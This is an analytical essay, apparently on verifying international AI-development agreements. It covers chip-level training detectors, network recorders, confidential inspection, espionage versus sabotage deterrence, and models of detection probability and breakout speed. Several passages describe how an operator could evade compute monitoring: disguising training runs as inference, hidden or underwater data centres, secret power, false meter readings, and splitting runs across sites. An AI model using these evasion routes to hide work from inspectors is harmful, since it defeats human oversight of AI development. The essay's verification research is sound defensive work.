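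These are very good results, but they come from a single chip running a small model. At the same rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. That estimate is crude because it is based on one false alarm. But a large training run should disturb thousands of chips at once, so inspectors might be able to ignore isolated alarms. Kimpson couldn't test this with one chip. He also didn't test the detector against an operator who studied it and adapted. When he let training contaminate the original recording of permitted work, the software could miss hidden training without any sign that it had failed.

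A perfect detector of this kind could show that chips supposedly answering questions were training a model instead, but that wouldn't be enough to show that a developer had broken the duty to declare. Developers would still be allowed to train small models without declaring them, so inspectors would also have to work out how large the run was and whether it was part of a larger one.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the developer would save copies of the model during training and record the data used between one copy and the next. Inspectors would pick some of these intervals at random, repeat the training and compare the results with the saved copies. They would need further tests to catch a forged record. They would also need computers that both sides trusted, because they would be handling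 the developer's model.

Devices on the cables between chips could supply more evidence by recording a sample of the data passing through. Inspectors could then look for traffic that the declared work doesn't explain. Baker and colleagues think some of these devices could be added to existing data centers, but that recording all the data would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

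The chips could instead keep signed records of their own work, which would give inspectors the most complete information. Some chips already have security features that could help, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these would withstand a determined government. Researchers with small budgets have broken similar features several times, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing insecure chips with 4 million new H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

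Cryptography might eventually reduce the need to trust the hardware. A developer can produce a mathematical proof that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs, but generating the proof takes a lot of extra computing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures this extra computing for several tasks, including small-scale training, and lists seven problems researchers must solve before such proofs are practical.

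Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting what the chips can do by having operators divide them into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry questions and answers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips normally exchange when they train a model together. A group of 128 H100s alone would need about six years to reach 10^25 operations. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code. However, researchers are finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, which would make the limit less effective.

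Some of these methods have gone through laboratory tests, while others exist only on paper.

| Method | Furthest stage | Main thing still to show |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring current | Tests on single chips (Kimpson) | That it works across a data center, against an operator who adapts |
| Recording network traffic | Pilot on one rack of chips in progress; a published design for a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic | That devices can record enough of a large cluster's traffic |
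| Repeating parts of a run | Research protocols; a pilot in progress | That inspectors can catch forged records without exposing the model |
| Signed records from chips | Limited versions in existing products | That a government with physical access can't tamper with them |
| Cryptographic proof | Measurements on small workloads | That the cost is bearable for a frontier model |
| Requiring several parties to unlock a training run | No prototype (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) | Nearly everything |

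The gateway design comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). The pilots belong to Amodo, a hardware engineering company that also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a rack of H200s on which the company is combining network recorders with a system for repeating computations. It also describes a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including the failures. The account comes from the companies building the equipment and gives no results.

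Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments can't verify rules on data center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and deploy devices outside the chips in as little as several months, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. Baker and colleagues stress that precise monitoring might need a separate device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. If these estimates are right, a government that needed an agreement next year could have working devices but not a complete system, which would take several years.

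Slow progress on verification is weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable, because the work has received so little funding. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach, and an expected $2 million to $10 million the following year for related work.

Agreements cannot yet be verified for this part of the duty to declare. The stronger claim that violations are undetectable is much less convincing, because several independent methods look promising and none of the obstacles seems permanent. But engineers still have to show that the methods work at full scale against a government trying to defeat them.

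### Looking for undeclared sites

The claim that violations are undetectable is stronger for chips that inspectors never see. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. One percent of that remainder would be more than three times the 10,000 chips that can pass the threshold in a month.

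Public records can't rule out a hidden data center, but that doesn't mean anyone is hiding one. Governments could search sales and building records, examine electricity use, ask to visit suspicious buildings, and use their intelligence agencies. But smaller sites leave fewer records and look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of verification.

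Developers could also spread a training run across several small sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers. Harack and colleagues assume that training across sites will work almost as well as training in one place. If they are right, searching for large buildings will become less useful over time. The most powerful consumer graphics chips would also be hard to monitor because many more people own them, and Harack and colleagues consider them nearly as capable as specialized AI chips.

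Because of these limits, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. If every new chip goes into a monitored site, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. A cheater could still use any chips it had hidden by then, but it couldn't easily replace or add to them.

A hidden run just over 10^25 operations might well go undetected, at least in the early years of an agreement, but a run 100 times larger would be much easier to find. Any claim that AI violations are undetectable therefore needs to specify the size of the violation.

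### Interviewing staff

A secret training run needs people as well as chips. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues point out that these lists probably omit builders, maintenance workers and suppliers who might notice a violation.

Inspectors could interview a selection of these people regularly and in private. The parties could agree beforehand which questions inspectors may ask, to protect unrelated secrets. A whistleblower program could add anonymous reporting and rewards. For this to work, governments would have to let their citizens talk to foreign inspectors and not punish them for it.

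If each person who knew about a violation had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a secret shared by 20 people would have an 18 percent chance of coming out. With 287 people, the chance would be 94 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and independence is a generous assumption because a government could choose loyal staff, watch them closely and frighten all of them at once. A large group might then keep a secret almost as well as a small one.

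Governments could start interviews much sooner than they could install new hardware. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programs are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the results depend heavily on the number and loyalty of the people involved. They also expect AI to take over more of the work, which would leave fewer people to interview.

Interviews are especially useful alongside technical checks, because someone who wants to tamper with sensors or divert chips usually needs help, and each helper is a possible witness. Interviews also don't depend on a building's size or electricity use, so they may be the best available check on small and dispersed sites, although they can't prove that no such site exists.

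### Why training is easier to check than ideas

All of these checks work better on training than on research, because large training runs need far more equipment than developing new ideas does. Baker and colleagues considered basing verification on algorithms or electricity instead of chips, but concluded that algorithms leave too small a physical trace and electricity has too many other uses.

Inspectors also need something definite to check, such as whether a number exceeds a threshold. A ban on dangerous research would require them to judge where an idea might lead, and experts often disagree about that.

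Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, make a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. Inspectors under the INF Treaty distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test for harmful behavior. The lack of a test is a serious problem for rules about what a model might do, but it matters less for a duty to declare, because inspectors can count chips and measure electrical current without deciding whether a model is dangerous.

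The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is, and it becomes a worse one as algorithms improve. Daley adds that developers can get more out of an existing model without new training by letting it compute for longer on each question. An agreement could therefore gradually stop limiting dangerous AI even if verification worked perfectly.

Governments can respond by lowering the threshold, or by limiting large experiments and how developers use their models. Baker and colleagues don't expect any of this to work forever. They think verification can track the most advanced models while societies prepare for the time when many people can build similar ones.

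### When checking exposes secrets

More intrusive checks give inspectors better evidence of compliance but also more opportunities to spy. Before the United States and the Soviet Union settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, they discussed a comprehensive ban that would also have covered underground tests. Early in 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The inspections would have helped the Americans tell explosions from earthquakes, but could also have helped them gather intelligence.

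Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who study why arms control agreements are so rare, to explain the general problem. In their account, a state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses the first state could exploit in a later crisis. The problem is worst when nobody can check compliance from outside and inspectors must enter buildings where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

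The same chips in an AI data center may serve customers, train new models and analyze intelligence for the government. An inspector who checks whether a training run exceeded the agreed threshold might also learn how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power, which sites its military uses, and how a company trains its best models. Even a record of electric current, if it distinguishes training from other work, could show a competitor when a company trains and for how long.

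Daley thinks better technology can make this worse. AI can help inspectors recognize a forbidden run, but it can also help them infer other things from the same records, perhaps years later with better tools. The inspected country therefore hands over less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which expose more secrets and make the inspected country even more reluctant to share.

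A country could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but during the debate over the test ban nobody knew how practical this was. Daley, citing Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, says opponents of the ban made the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Someone could do the same with AI by describing one imaginable way after another to hide a run, each of which would seem to require another kind of access.

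This argument assumes that inspectors can learn more about compliance only by learning more about everything else. Inspection that protects confidential information is meant to show compliance without revealing the rest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the study by Harack and colleagues, describes the ideal as a system that shows one side that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets.

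Harack and colleagues explain how this might work for a declared training run. Equipment in the developer's data center would produce a short digital fingerprint of the code and data during the run. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the code or data, but changing either one later would produce a different fingerprint. The developer would then send the full record to a neutral data center that both countries had helped to build and inspect. Computers there would check that the record matched the fingerprint and that the run followed the rules, then report the result to both governments.

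Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of a similar facility so that neither side has to rely entirely on the other's good faith. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, so that it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the exits and communications, to make sure only the results got out.

In the *Lawfare* article *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools of this kind could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. If he is right, inspectors who need more certainty could run another test inside the neutral data center instead of asking to see more themselves. Each test would still reveal a little information, so the parties would have to limit the number of tests.

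Daley supports this approach and says an agreement should let the inspected country confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. But he considers it a conjecture that such filtering would work against a hostile government. He cites research that reduced unnecessary disclosure in six narrow verification tasks. That result is encouraging, but it is far from a test in a working data center. The neutral data center would also need hardware that neither side had secretly altered, and the risk of such tampering is one reason signed records from chips are unreliable today.

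Monitoring would in any case show each country where the other's large data centers were and how many chips they held. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a comparable disclosure when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Models and the methods for training them are the secrets that most need protection, because a rival could use them as soon as it obtained them.

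Daley recommends that the two countries begin testing equipment together before they negotiate a treaty, and measure both what each system detects and what it reveals. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing similar work for the nuclear test ban and laid much of the groundwork for its monitoring system. Daley thinks an AI group would have to work in much shorter cycles.

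## Whether espionage can replace inspection

Inspectors need the owner's permission to enter a data center. A state that relies on the threat of sabotage lacks that permission, at least at first, so it has to learn about its rival's projects from spies, satellites and hackers. The state must find a project, judge that it is dangerous, and strike before the project succeeds.

This is a problem for anyone who prefers sabotage to a treaty because they think treaty violations would be undetectable. Espionage good enough for a state to know when to strike can also reveal many violations. Without it, the threat of sabotage fails for the same reason as the treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly avoid this problem, since they object only that verification mechanisms are missing, but the problem limits what others can use MAIM to prove.

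The argument assumes that a saboteur and a party to a treaty need the same information. They need much of the same information, but some of the differences favor sabotage.

### What espionage can find

Espionage is most useful when the data center is large. Scher and Thiergart list spies, leaks and surveillance of communications among the ways to verify a treaty, along with analysis of the power grid. A data center with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts, and they cite an estimate that only about 500 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts in 2023. An intelligence agency would therefore have a fairly short list to check. Scher and Thiergart think an owner might be able to stay off the list by generating power secretly, since some aircraft carriers have reactors of about the right size.

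Small sites are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a small data center uses electricity much as a hospital, hotel or cold-storage warehouse does. Sensors can pick up noise and vibration from cooling equipment, but they only help confirm a suspicion about a particular building and are not a practical way to search a whole country.

A state could also try to hide a data center under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible there, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. An ordinary industrial building would be easier to set up in secret, because equipment can arrive in normal shipments and nobody notices the staff. Listening devices might help to find an underwater site, but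 their usefulness would depend on the inspection rights in the agreement.

An agency that has found a data center may still not know what the chips are doing. Permission to install a power meter can help it find out. In an experiment reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a meter outside the chips caught most training runs within a day, even though the operator had hidden them among declared work answering requests. With the best disguise, about one run in seven went undetected for a day, but the operator then needed 93 percent more computing to train the model equally well. A spy might manage to plant a similar meter, but would have to keep it secret and couldn't stop an owner who found it from feeding it false readings. Inspectors could install the meter openly and seal it against tampering.

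On the other hand, a saboteur can ignore many of the sites that a treaty has to cover. A cheater could break the imagined deal with 10,000 hidden chips, but a project capable of producing superintelligence would probably need far more, at least for now. Espionage could therefore be good enough for MAIM and still miss violations of the deal.

This only partly answers the original argument. The two countries could set a treaty's limit much higher, so that it covered only the huge projects MAIM is supposed to deter. Espionage would then be about as useful for the treaty as for MAIM.

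### The observability problem

Finding a data center is easier than working out how close its owner is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers in August 2025, argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate this difficulty. Chips and data centers are the easiest to watch, but new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much. If the United States saw China stockpiling advanced chips, it might sabotage what turned out to be a nationwide cloud computing service. It might also overlook a new model design and do nothing while China built superintelligence.

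Arnold gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. Many companies develop AI, often at several sites, so there is a lot to watch. Each government would want to hide its progress and might spread false reports that it was behind. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for anyone to notice and respond. A government that feared such a breakthrough might attack on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting this, might attack first.

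A spy inside the right laboratory would learn more, but perhaps not enough to judge how dangerous its AI is. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that rivals may be unable to judge this even if a country develops AI in the open. David Abecassis writes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers cannot predict how good their own next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and that they can improve a model considerably after training it. Someone who stole all their files would be just as uncertain.

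A treaty partly avoids this problem if it limits something inspectors can count, because its negotiators have already judged, perhaps badly, what is dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Arnold and other critics in September 2025, also in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that they do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think MAIM would make such a race less dangerous, because states would discuss red lines, warn each other and begin with mild forms of sabotage.

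This is a good answer to someone who would rather race, because racing states would be just as ignorant of each other's progress and would have done less to prepare for misunderstandings. But inspectors would reduce that ignorance, so it doesn't answer someone who prefers inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja accept as much when they say that verification could eventually supplement espionage.

They respond that most projections give an intelligence recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. Abecassis worries that it might take days or weeks. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that states must detect dangerous development and respond to it before the other side completes its breakout. Suppose spies need two months to notice a recursion and leaders need another month to decide what to do. A six-month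 recursion would leave three months for sabotage, but a six-week recursion would end before the spies noticed it.

Delaney, writing alone in December 2025, pointed out that a very slow recursion would also be a problem for MAIM, because the United States might never gain a decisive advantage and China would have little reason to attack. If the recursion were too fast, China might notice too late. He thinks one lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond.

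Delaney is fairly confident that China could follow American projects, because it has capable spies and American security is probably too weak to keep them out. He is less sure that China would understand what it saw, since forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than tracking its development.

Partly for these reasons, he estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. He expects China to become more aware of this danger, but thinks its leaders may struggle to take something so futuristic seriously. He then gives about 60 percent to serious Chinese sabotage, because China would have strong strategic reasons for it but its leaders and institutions would find the decision difficult. He gives another 60 percent to the United States backing down, because he thinks a determined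 China could do real damage without nuclear weapons and the United States would badly want to avoid a major war.

Delaney's three estimates together give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working. If perfect intelligence made China certain of the danger and changed nothing else, the chance would rise only to 36 percent. Most of Delaney's doubt is therefore about what governments would do with the information. The same doubt applies to a treaty, since governments may also fail to punish a violation that everyone can see.

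### How well outsiders have judged AI projects

The best-known recent test of espionage went badly. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised financial markets and much of the technology industry. Arnold quotes a report in *The Cipher Brief* that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many leading AI developers, said they had not expected it. The report infers that American intelligence agencies had given no adequate warning. That inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because officials can be surprised by something their own analysts had noticed.

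R1 was also fairly small. At the speed assumed for the imagined deal, 2,000 H100s could perform its roughly 4 × 10^24 operations in about two months. They would draw about 2.6 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The imagined deal would have allowed the run, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have banned it. The surprise is therefore a warning for treaties with very low limits as well as for MAIM. It is weaker evidence about a project 100 times larger.

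DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to use, so it wasn't trying to hide what the model could do. Arnold notes that open models from leading Chinese companies give outsiders some transparency. But a government preparing a bid for dominance would presumably keep its best model to itself.

Outsiders' estimates of the American lead have been fairly consistent. Wildeford and Delaney put it at about six months in 2025, and IFP at about eight months in 2026. But outside analysts can compare only the models they know about, so their agreement is weak evidence that nobody secretly has a much better one. Chip counts also have gaps, since about a sixth of the frontier AI chips in Epoch's count belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Intelligence agencies may know more, but they rarely publish their successes.

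One government may also be better at spying on the other's AI projects. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, because security at American laboratories is poor and an open society gives spies more opportunities. Chinese companies have close ties to a government that can watch its citizens with few restrictions. If he is right, China might know when to sabotage an American project while the United States remained unsure about a Chinese one, and the threat of sabotage would then deter the United States more than China.

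American policy could reduce China's advantage. Amodei and IFP both want better protection for American models, mainly to stop theft and distillation. Such protection would help the United States keep its lead, but it could also hide the information China would need to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

Stealing a model's weights might even stabilize the standoff. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's post suggests that such theft arguably maims the project, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A state could then respond without damaging anything. This would work less well for China, which might not have enough chips to compete even with the same model. Arnold also fears that such theft would raise tensions.

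### Acting on suspicion

One clear advantage of sabotage over a treaty is that a state has to convince only itself before it acts. Enforcing a treaty usually requires evidence that other governments will accept, especially if the penalty is sanctions. That evidence might be plans that an engineer has secretly passed on. If the state published them, the rival could identify the engineer, and the state would lose its source. A saboteur could use the plans without showing them to anyone.

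But a state can also lose its sources through sabotage, because an attack on exactly the right machine shows the victim that someone has been leaking information. Methods of attack can also stop working once they have been used. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage would remain possible after each side had learned from earlier attacks and strengthened its defenses.

A treaty can protect secret sources if it allows inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The accusing state would use its spy's information to choose a building, then let the inspectors find evidence that everyone could see. Baker and colleagues similarly think that satellite images, news reports and social media posts are especially useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. The accused state might still guess why the inspectors had come, but it would have fewer clues to the source than if the plans had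 appeared in a newspaper.

Inspectors also make false alarms less costly. Let p be the probability that a suspected project is dangerous, L the harm from leaving a dangerous project alone, and C the harm from acting against a harmless one. If acting would stop a dangerous project, a state should act when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that L is 100, and that C is 25 for a missile strike, 10 for a covert cyberattack and 1 for an unnecessary inspection. The state should then launch missiles only if p is above 20 percent and use a cyberattack only if p is above 9 percent, but it should ask for an inspection if p is above 1 percent.

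Suppose the rival has 50 large data centers, one of which contains a dangerous project. The state's spies have a 90 percent chance of flagging that one and a 10 percent chance of flagging each of the others. On average they will flag about six sites, and each flagged site has only about a 16 percent chance of being the dangerous one. That gives the state good reason to request six inspections, but not to launch six missile strikes. Fairly good espionage can therefore be enough to support a treaty with inspections but not deterrence by missiles.

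These numbers are invented, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence ten times as much would set L at 1,000 and launch missiles whenever p was above about 2 percent. It would therefore attack all six sites, about five of them harmless. Mazarr has roughly this danger in mind in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He and two RAND colleagues had already warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

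The victim could also misunderstand the attack. Delaney suggests that if China fired conventional missiles at American data centers, the United States might be unable to tell that they weren't nuclear. Cyberattacks carry some of the same risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 review of American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

Hendrycks and Khoja would have states start with milder steps, so that they could signal growing concern and give the rival time to back down. This reduces the harm from a false alarm. In the example, a covert cyberattack on each of the six sites would be worth the risk. But mild sabotage may not achieve much, because, as Abecassis notes, developers can go back to a saved copy of a model if someone corrupts their training run. He also reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States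 and China often slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but he had yet to see an exercise in which they stopped AI development. He admits that this is a small sample. If it is representative, the sabotage that a state could reasonably use on mere suspicion might be too weak to deter a determined rival.

### Demanding inspections by threat

Proponents of MAIM hope a state could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular. To make the threat, a state must say what would trigger an attack, and then notice when that trigger occurs. If the trigger is an intelligence recursion inside a data center, the state may need inspectors to notice it, but the state was supposed to get the inspectors by making the threat.

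He says a possible way out is to threaten something other than the suspicious project, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. But this would be blackmail on a scale he considers unprecedented, and states would have reason to resist it. He adds that any access they granted under pressure would need very careful scrutiny.

Hendrycks and Khoja's account of escalation suggests another answer. They argue that if a state fortifies its project and ignores demands for transparency, its rivals will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. The trigger would then be the refusal itself, which is easy to see. This breaks the circle, but a refusal is poor evidence that a state is seeking dominance. A government might refuse because it feared that inspectors would learn military secrets or steal its companies' methods.

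A country might also fortify its data centers because it feared sabotage. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM includes formal promises not to attack the other side's AI, but he would also have the United States conceal, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. Hiding and hardening sites makes sense for a country that wants to survive an attack, but if both countries did it, each would find it harder to tell what the other was doing, and inspectors under a later treaty would have more hidden sites to find. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat such hardening as a warning sign, though Mazarr would consider it stabilizing.

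Abecassis proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at something outsiders can observe, such as advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. This would delay some of the benefits of AI, but a state wouldn't need a spy in the laboratory to recognize a violation, and it would have more time to respond.

Barnett and Scher suggest further steps that would make a standoff more stable. Countries could start tracking AI chips now, before anyone builds a secret data center, and ban data centers in bunkers or submarines. They could also dismantle some of their data centers or chip factories, so that a breakout would take longer. A state could adopt some of these measures alone, but it would be foolish to dismantle its own data centers without checking that its rival had done the same. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that some of these changes would make the standoff resemble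 the arrangement they prefer, in which countries closely monitor one another's AI and can stop dangerous work.

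## How much certainty and warning an agreement needs

No monitoring system would catch every violation of an AI agreement, and it wouldn't have to. A government will comply if it expects cheating to leave it worse off than complying. That depends on how much it could gain by cheating and how likely it is to get away with it. The same inspectors and equipment could therefore be good enough for one agreement but not for another.

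Governments have judged nuclear treaties in much this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Opinions about which violations are significant have changed. In his 1985 SIPRI study, Krass linked the "adequate" verification standard, developed in the 1960s and 1970s, to the belief that a few extra weapons made no difference when both superpowers already had so many. He linked the later "effective" standard to officials who thought even a slight superiority was worth having.

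The IAEA aims for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). That figure is a choice, and an AI agreement might need a higher or lower one.

### When compliance pays

Let R be the value to a government of an agreement that both sides keep, T the value of a violation that nobody catches in time, and P the value of a violation that the other side does catch in time. Let d be the chance of catching it in time. If T is greater than P, compliance pays when

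R ≥ d × P + (1 − d) × T, or equivalently d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Suppose, for illustration, that R is 6 and P is 2. If a successful violation is worth 10, the monitors need a 50 percent chance of catching it in time. If it is worth 100, they need about 96 percent. The IAEA's 90 percent would be enough for a violation worth up to 42.

The required chance of detection rises toward 100 percent as the prize for cheating grows, but it stays below that as long as the violator would lose something by getting caught. Anyone who insists on perfect verification is assuming that the prize is infinite or that getting caught carries no penalty.

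The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends heavily on the penalty. If P is 5.9, a violator who is caught ends up almost as well off as if it had complied, so deterrence requires a 98 percent chance of detection even for the smaller prize of 10. If P is 6 or more, even certain detection is not enough, which is what the claim that an agreement would be unenforceable amounts to. If sanctions or sabotage reduced P to −50, a 63 percent chance of detection would be enough even for a prize of 100. Governments can therefore make up for weak inspections with a harsher response, provided that the violator believes they would carry it out.

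Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the same condition in a model of a pause between two AI powers. He assigns values of 2.5 to mutual restraint, 3.2 to a successful breakout and 1 to a renewed race, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government might accept those odds if it were confident of its rival's motives, but otherwise it would want enough monitoring to stop most violations, including those against the violator's own interests.

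The two governments may also value the agreement differently. In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan attracts China by giving it time to catch up, a concession Washington would reject. In the formula, concessions that raise R for one government lower it for the other, and the one with less to lose needs closer watching.

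### Counting the chances to catch a violation

Suppose monitors check once a month, and each check has an independent 40 percent chance of finding a violation. If the violator needs three months to gain a decisive lead, the monitors have a 78 percent chance of finding the violation first (1 − 0.6³). If it needs twelve months, they have a 99.8 percent chance (1 − 0.6¹²). A prize of 100 requires a 96 percent chance, so this monitoring falls short in the first case and is more than enough in the second.

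The response takes time too. If the other side needs a month to stop the project or restart its own, only two of the three monthly checks are early enough to help, and the chance of catching the violation in time falls to 64 percent. If the response takes three months, even perfect monitoring would catch the violation too late.

We can now state the claim that violations would be detected too late more exactly. Let q be the chance that one check finds the violation, and n the number of checks that fit into the breakout after subtracting the time needed to respond. The claim is that, even with the best monitoring available,

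1 − (1 − q)ⁿ < (T − R) / (T − P)

Whether this is true depends on how long a breakout takes, how quickly others can respond, and how much a successful violator would gain. Someone can consistently think it is true of superintelligence but false of a deal that stops AI development much earlier.

The assumption that the checks are independent is generous to the monitors, because inspectors who miss a disguised building in January will probably miss it in February for the same reason. If one hiding place in five escaped every check, the monitors' chance of detecting a violation could never exceed 80 percent, even if the breakout took years. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, so this limit may matter. But the violator has to build and equip a secret site before it can train anything there, which gives the monitors some extra months.

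The warning time can also shrink while everyone complies. In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, doubling their computing power every six months. One country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would need twelve months to reach the leader's frozen level. It would take that long because 81 percent of its progress had been coming from the leader's ideas, and that help fades as the gap closes. After two years of the pause, its additional chips would cut the time to less than six months, even though the gap between the two countries' models had not changed.

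The monitors have to work harder each month to make up for this, and after about 19 months the cost exceeds what either country gains from the agreement. The agreement could last about 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could never begin if it cost twice as much.

Close rivals have even less time. If the trailing country had as much computing power as the leader and needed none of the leader's ideas, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. This somewhat supports Aschenbrenner's view that near-equals would struggle to keep an agreement. Some of what Amodei recommends could make an agreement easier to keep, because halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower would add almost three months to the warning time.

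Gan presents these figures as an illustration. They depend on payoffs he chose and on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself. In his scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day and met no response would overtake the leader during a three-year pause, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. More generally, a pause becomes less stable if chips keep piling up. An agreement that also limited the number of chips would slow or stop this.

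### How fast a breakout could be

The speed of a breakout depends mainly on how much AI can accelerate AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI systems are on track to do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years.

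If AI research were fully automated, each discovery would improve the automated researchers, but the next discovery would usually be harder to make. Progress would accelerate only if the first effect were stronger. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from three subfields of AI research suggesting that it is. If those estimates held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

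Several things could hinder an intelligence explosion. New ideas need testing, and if the tests have to grow along with the largest models, limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't produce an explosion. Training runs can take three months or more, although developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI has to both do more of the research tasks and do them with less computing power. The slower of these two improvements sets the overall speed, because the tasks that AI still can't do become the bottleneck.

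Chan and colleagues write that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, though they think newer systems are probably approaching that point. They cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This is one company's measurement of itself, and completing tasks under supervision is still some way from running a research program without people. But the trend is fast enough that a negotiator shouldn't assume breakout will stay slow.

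Suppose a lead of one year, measured at today's pace of progress, would be decisive. At that pace, monthly checks like those above would have a 99.8 percent chance of finding a violation before it succeeded. If research were ten times faster, there would be time for only one monthly check, and the chance would fall to 40 percent. Weekly checks of the same quality would raise it to 92 percent. That is close to what the prize of 100 requires, but it leaves no time to respond.

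How much warning an agreement gives depends heavily on where it sets the limit on AI development. If the limit comes before research is fully automated, a violator must first go through the slow part of the acceleration and might need more than a year to reach the tenfold pace. If the agreement permits fully automated research and forbids only the last step, a violator could begin at the fast pace. This is an argument for an early limit, though a limit that is too low would let violators use smaller and better hidden sites.

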